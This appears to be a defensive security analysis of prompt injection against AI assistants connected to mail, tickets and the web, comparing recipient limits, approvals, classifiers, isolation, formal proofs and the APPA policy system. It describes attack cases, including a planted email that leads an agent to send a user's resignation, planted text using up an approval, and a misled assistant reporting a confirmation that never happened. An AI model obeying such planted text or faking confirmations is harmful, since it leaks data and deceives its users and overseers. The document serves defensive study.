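Limiting who the assistant can email protects data even when it has read both a stranger's email and a confidential file. The Proton Mail server records where it first found each address. The assistant can write to an address from a message's sender or recipient fields, but not to one that appeared only in the text or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't edit.

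This limit on recipients blocks the common injected instruction to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address. It still lets the assistant reply to anyone who writes in, as a mail assistant must, so it treats honest and dishonest correspondents the same. A fixed list of approved recipients is stricter, but someone has to update it for every new customer.

Web requests need a similar limit. For a travel assistant, Meta recommends opening only addresses that come from trusted sources and never ones the assistant has composed, since those can contain private data. Blocking all outgoing requests is simpler and stronger, but the assistant then can't look up anything current. The block also has to cover every outlet, and Atlassian's web-search switch for Rovo missed one. Neither limit prevents the assistant from deleting a file or giving a false answer.

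### How carefully people approve actions

Many products fall back on asking the user before the assistant acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a programming tool. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

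Approving an email may be easier than approving a line of code, because most people can recognise a strange recipient. But the same fatigue could set in if an assistant asks for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval and 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people examine a decision more carefully when it covers a whole task, although they may also have rejected plans because they wanted the work done differently.

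The program that asks for approval also needs to be outside the model's control. In the Proton Mail server, the assistant reports that the user has confirmed a message. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a misled assistant could report a confirmation that never happened.

Anthropic has responded by replacing most individual approvals with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% with no safeguards beyond the model, so this test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. In Apollo Research's tests, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

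Anthropic announced in October 2026 that the classifier would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. For those users, the classifier will make many decisions that a person used to make. The published tests cover coding, so it's unclear how well the classifier judges an ordinary-looking reply to a customer.

### The Rule of Two with mail and tickets

An assistant that reads mail and support tickets and can answer both has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, private data, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. The rule allows an unsupervised agent only two, so a company has to give one up:

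| What the company gives up | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Search mail written by trusted staff and send messages | A colleague forwards planted text, or an insider writes it |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answer one customer's ticket using public help pages | The assistant gives a false answer or closes the ticket |
| Changes and outside communication | Read mail and tickets, and draft replies | An employee sends a misleading draft |

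A support desk has to read customers' tickets, but it may be able to answer many of them without opening the mailbox. The company could therefore use one assistant for tickets and another for internal mail. The assistant that reads a customer's planted text would then have no access to the manager's correspondence.

The separation fails if a summary or shared memory carries the customer's words from the ticket assistant to the mail assistant. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) recommends analysing how the permissions of several agents may combine, since each agent can look harmless on its own.

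Meta also allows an agent to change its combination within a session. It might search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way because the web text remains in the context. If the agent could communicate again, instructions in that text could cause it to send out the internal data it had read.

The rule is easy to remember and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, but it understates the risk of some combinations. Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "safe", even though an assistant with untrusted input and the ability to make changes can still post false replies or close tickets without seeing any private data. Meta is more cautious in its list of limitations, where it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also ignores how much access each property involves, so an assistant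 that reads one internal wiki counts the same as one that also reads the payroll and every contract.

The rule's exception for supervised agents is probably its weakest part. It allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable check. Anthropic's experiment suggests that human approval often won't be reliable, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The rule also fits background tasks badly, because nobody may be there to approve anything.

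### What administrators can control

PromptArmor compares the settings that let a company restrict connectors in several assistants:

| Assistant | Control over whole connectors | Finer control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Enable or delete each connector | Always allow a tool, require approval or block it |
| ChatGPT | Enable or disable each app | Allow all actions, only reading, or a chosen set; limit apps to certain roles |
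| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Enable or disable each source | Release a source to chosen users first |

Claude and ChatGPT let administrators control individual operations, so an administrator could allow searches of a mailbox but block sending. The Copilot settings in PromptArmor's comparison mostly control who can use a source, although Microsoft's federated connectors are read-only. In Google's Gemini Enterprise, administrators choose which sources to connect, and the GeminiJack attack could search only those sources.

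In ChatGPT, an administrator who has chosen a custom set of actions can automatically allow all actions that a vendor adds later, allow only new read actions, or keep new actions off. Without the last option, an update could give the assistant a way to send data out that nobody at the company had reviewed. Apps are off by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans but on in its Business plan, so a company on that plan will limit the risk only if it knows about it.

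OpenAI also offers a stricter setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits the display of images.

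On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections and write actions but allows data that ChatGPT has already synced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off any app, and administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. The mode doesn't change memory or file uploads, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Users of personal and small-business accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

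For managed workspaces, OpenAI ranks connected actions by how easily they could leak data. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky than writing to one, but warns that the app can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants. It advises administrators to allow a write action only if they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. A support desk can't meet that condition when its assistant replies to tickets, because the customer who reads the reply may be the attacker.

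## Whether the risk can be bounded as connectors are added

A company that restricts each connector may still want to know whether its total risk stays below some limit as it adds more. "Bounded" risk could mean that attacks succeed at no more than a certain rate, that a successful attack can reach only certain data and actions, or that certain flows of information cannot occur. Each claim needs different evidence, and a new connector affects each one differently.

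### How often an attack succeeds

Suppose an assistant follows the planted instructions in 0.1% of the malicious messages it reads, and that the messages are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that the assistant resists all of 1,000 messages is 0.999^1000, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With a success rate ten times lower, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is still about 10%. To keep it below 1%, the assistant could follow only about one malicious message in 100,000. Connectors raise the chance by bringing in more messages. At the original success rate, a new ticket system that adds another 1,000 malicious messages raises it from 63% to 86%, even though the model is no easier to fool.

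Real attempts aren't independent, as tests by the security company Gray Swan show. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent:

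| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Assuming independence overstates the danger in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, 99 out of 100 companies are immune to an attacker's method, and the method works on the assistant at the remaining company one time in ten. The average success rate is still 0.1%, as before, but an attacker who sends 1,000 messages to one randomly chosen company has only about a 1% chance of any success. If that company is the vulnerable one, about 100 of the messages will work. Dependence can therefore make a breach less likely but much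 worse. It can also spread a breach across companies that use the same assistant, because they share its weaknesses.

The chance of at least one success is at most the number of messages multiplied by the success rate per message, even if the outcomes aren't independent. At a success rate of 0.1%, this limit is 10% for 100 messages, but it reaches 100% for 1,000 messages, which makes it useless. These figures also hold only if the success rate stays at 0.1%, and attackers work to raise it.

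OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The attacking model tests a planted text in a simulator and revises it based on the agent's simulated response before using it. It found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

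A later, much stronger version, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, whereas human attackers succeeded in 13%. A company relying on the human figure would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but Cato's researchers had AI agents help develop the ReLeak attacks, so outsiders can automate the search for attacks too.

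Even the ranking of models depends on the attacks. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was more robust than the two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks reversed the order, with average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Measured rates are useful for comparing models on the same attacks, but they don't put an upper bound on a new attacker's success rate.

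### What a successful attack can reach

Software outside the model can limit what an attack reaches, and rewording the planted text doesn't change that limit. Suppose a company has nine connectors, and each one is a writable source, a private store and an outlet. A single assistant with all nine has 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible paths for data theft. Three isolated assistants with three connectors each would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths apiece, for a total of 81. A planted message could then expose at most three private stores instead of nine.

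Isolation also slows the growth in risk. A tenth connector of the same kind would add 271 paths to the single assistant, but only 37 if the company added it to one of the three groups. If the company starts a new group whenever every existing group has three connectors, the number of paths grows in proportion to the number of connectors, rather than to the cube of that number as it does with a single assistant.

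Connectors in different groups, however, can no longer work together. Nine connectors form 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are in the same group. A support assistant with the ticket system, customer records and support mailbox could answer most complaints, but it couldn't check an invoice or look up a bug in the engineers' task list. An employee would have to find that information and give it to the assistant. A company can reduce this loss by grouping the connectors that people most often use together.

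Several ordinary arrangements would break the isolation:

- The assistants share a memory or a search index, so text that one of them saves can influence another.
- One mailbox belongs to two groups.
- An assistant passes a task, along with a customer's words, to an assistant in another group.
- The services exchange data themselves, as when Zendesk copies support emails into Jira.
- An employee pastes text from one assistant into another.

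The automatic copying is easy to miss because neither assistant is involved. Even if a security team separated the support and engineering assistants correctly, customers' text could still reach both.

Isolation also leaves 81 paths, any of which could be enough for a damaging theft. David C recommends a stricter rule that drops a model's privileges to those of the person whose information it is processing. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a customer's ticket could then open only what the customer could open, so the ticket could not expose the company's internal stores, however many were connected later. But the assistant also couldn't consult internal repair notes to write a better reply.

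### What a proof can establish

Some researchers want to prove that secret data cannot influence what an outsider sees. They usually state this property as noninterference. If an assistant runs twice with the same request and the same emails but a different salary in the payroll file, and an outsider would see exactly the same thing both times for any two salaries, then nothing about the salary has leaked. The same idea works for untrusted text. If changing a stranger's email never changes which payments the assistant makes, the stranger cannot control the payments.

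Testing can compare only some pairs of runs, while a proof covers all of them. Because a language model's outputs vary by chance, a proof has to compare the probabilities of the outcomes.

In February 2026, Garby and colleagues introduced the LLMbda calculus, the small programming language for agents that they used in their AgentDojo tests. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those in which the model writes and runs new code. The proof covers the same software that calls the model, so no separate implementation can introduce mistakes that the proof missed.

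A secret can still affect whether a program finishes, but the probability that the program doesn't finish limits how much can leak this way, so a program that always finishes leaks nothing this way. Another theorem shows that letting a programmer explicitly treat untrusted data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

A company that relies on a proof like this still has to get four things right.

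**The labels.** If a connector labels a stranger's forwarded email as trusted, the assistant can obey it without violating the theorem.

The software enforces the rules the company has written. If those rules mistakenly allow salary data to go to an outside accountant, the proof offers no protection.

The trusted software includes the connectors that supply the labels and the program that carries and checks them. An error in any of these can undo the guarantee.

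A proof covers only the information channels included in its model of the system. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak whether its policy had blocked an attempt. Each attempt would reveal only a yes or no, but a retry loop outside what CaMeL tracks would let an attacker repeat the attempt and recover a whole secret piece by piece.

Noninterference also rules out some useful work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The answer has to depend on the user's private calendar, so an assistant that does this job properly violates noninterference.

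Dongol therefore proposes comparing the assistant with an imaginary reference assistant that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted text. The real assistant is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can use it to tell two secrets apart could also do so with the reference assistant. A planted instruction to send the calendar adds no leak, since the attacker could have got the same information by asking for a meeting, but an instruction to include a password-reset code does, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

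Using the proof-checking program Isabelle, Dongol then proved or refuted this property for 25 small example agents. Some of the results are directly useful to anyone who designs an assistant:

| Protection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sending tool before the first untrusted read | No added leak | The tool is gone when the planted text arrives |
| Remove it in a later step | Leaks | Planted text can use the tool first |
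| Have the user approve the use of the sending tool | Leaks | Planted text can use up the approval to send something else |
| Have the user approve the exact message | No added leak in the messages themselves, but possibly in their timing | Only the approved message can go out, though perhaps earlier than planned |
| Mark untrusted text in the prompt | Leaks unless the model respects the marks | Nothing outside the model enforces them |

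Dongol also proved a general result for assistants that plan before reading. If the software permanently removes every tool that planted text could call, and does so as soon as the assistant reads anything untrusted, the planted text causes no additional leak through the content or order of the messages an attacker sees. This holds for any plan and for a model that obeys every instruction it finds. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call and that the secret doesn't affect when the model obeys.

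The examples show why a company can't certify connectors one at a time. An assistant that summarises email is secure with only the inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but it leaks if it has both. A proof that the assistant is secure with the inbox therefore gives little assurance once another connector is added. The general result still holds, provided that the company includes the new connector's tools among those the assistant loses.

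Dongol lists seven conditions that a real system must meet for the guarantee to hold, and some familiar features violate them. Every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through the software that enforces the restrictions, so a browser outside its control breaks the guarantee. A memory that carries retrieved text into a new session also breaks it. Showing an answer to the user must have no effect that the attacker can see, and EchoLeak's image request would have violated this condition. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations can't count as a trusted source.

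The proofs cover only leaks, so they don't rule out planted text making an assistant delete a file. They also exclude malicious tool descriptions, systems with several agents, and tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Most importantly, they exclude any assistant whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan to compare it with. Most assistants with connectors work this way.

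### What happens when a connector has no labels

Companies connect new services faster than anyone can label their data, so a design that needs complete labels from the start may never get used. If the software trusts unlabelled data, it may let an attack through, but if it distrusts all of it, it may block a good deal of harmless work that uses the new connector.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for unlabelled data. APPA, short for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, is software that checks an assistant's tool calls and their results. It marks unlabelled data as "unknown" and lets the assistant read and work with it until the assistant tries something for which the label matters.

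Suppose a company connects a survey service without labelling it. The assistant can read and summarise the responses. If it then tries to email the summary to a supplier, APPA must check whether the supplier may see the responses. It can use a routine the company has approved for this, such as one that looks up the survey's sharing settings. Each routine has a limit on how permissive a label it may assign. If no routine applies, or the routine fails, APPA blocks the email.

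Kravchenko and colleagues proved that this approach never allows a call that complete and correct labels would have blocked, as long as the approved routines don't assign overly permissive labels. The guarantee can therefore hold even when data from a new connector lacks labels, although the assistant may be unable to finish some tasks until someone supplies them.

But APPA checks the new connector's own actions only against the requirements the company has declared for that tool. If the survey service can also send invitations, the company has to declare that this is an outlet and state who may receive what. Otherwise APPA has no requirement to enforce when the assistant puts confidential text in an invitation.

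A wrong description is more dangerous than a missing one, because it doesn't trigger APPA to stop and look for the right label. APPA checks a tool's result again before the assistant reads it, but that check comes too late if one operation both reads a confidential record and emails it. To prevent the leak, APPA has to predict from the tool's description that the operation will add confidential data, and check the recipient against that prediction before the tool runs.

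In tests with three models, no attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA, and the assistants completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The runs reused 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 runs of different tasks would be. The attacks worked against assistants with permissive settings, so the result isn't merely due to ineffective attacks.

Much of APPA's usefulness came from giving the assistant a way to continue after a block. For example, APPA can suggest asking a manager to approve the blocked call, or have a temporary copy of the assistant read an untrusted page and return only a few fixed fields. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of a set of office tasks with all of APPA's features, 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35% without the suggested remedies. Security was perfect in all three cases, so testing only for attacks would have missed these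 differences.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, two organisations warned against expecting a complete solution to prompt injection. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a model doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He advised companies to put more effort into safeguards that don't rely on a model, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

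OpenAI wrote two weeks later that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It drew a somewhat different conclusion, putting more emphasis on finding new attacks quickly and training its models to resist them, alongside safeguards in the surrounding system.

More recent statements mostly agree that the problem remains open. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" in June. In July, Schneier on Security called prevention "impossible in the general case", while noting rapid progress in specific cases. A reader objected that the research cited for this concerns users' attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and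 that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, and David C's "may never" fits the evidence better than a claim of impossibility.

Researchers who favour architectural defences can accept all of this, because CaMeL, the LLMbda calculus, APPA and Dongol's restrictions are meant to limit the harm even when a model follows an injected instruction. The strongest argument for these defences is that a better attacker doesn't weaken a rule that software enforces. The main objections are that they need upkeep and that some work is lost. It is also unclear how much of the protection carries over to assistants that don't plan in advance.

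The case for relying on better models has become much stronger in 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time, and OpenAI found no loss in the model's ordinary abilities. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. A model that reliably ignored planted text would protect every connector without labels or lost work.

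These results don't yet justify removing other protections. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model may do worse against an attacker with different methods. It also failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 malicious messages a year could lead to more than 20 successful attacks.

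Better models may matter most for tasks where architecture helps least, such as when a manager asks the assistant to do whatever a customer's ticket says. A company that relies on the model to judge which requests are reasonable should give the assistant only the access that the company could tolerate a customer misusing.
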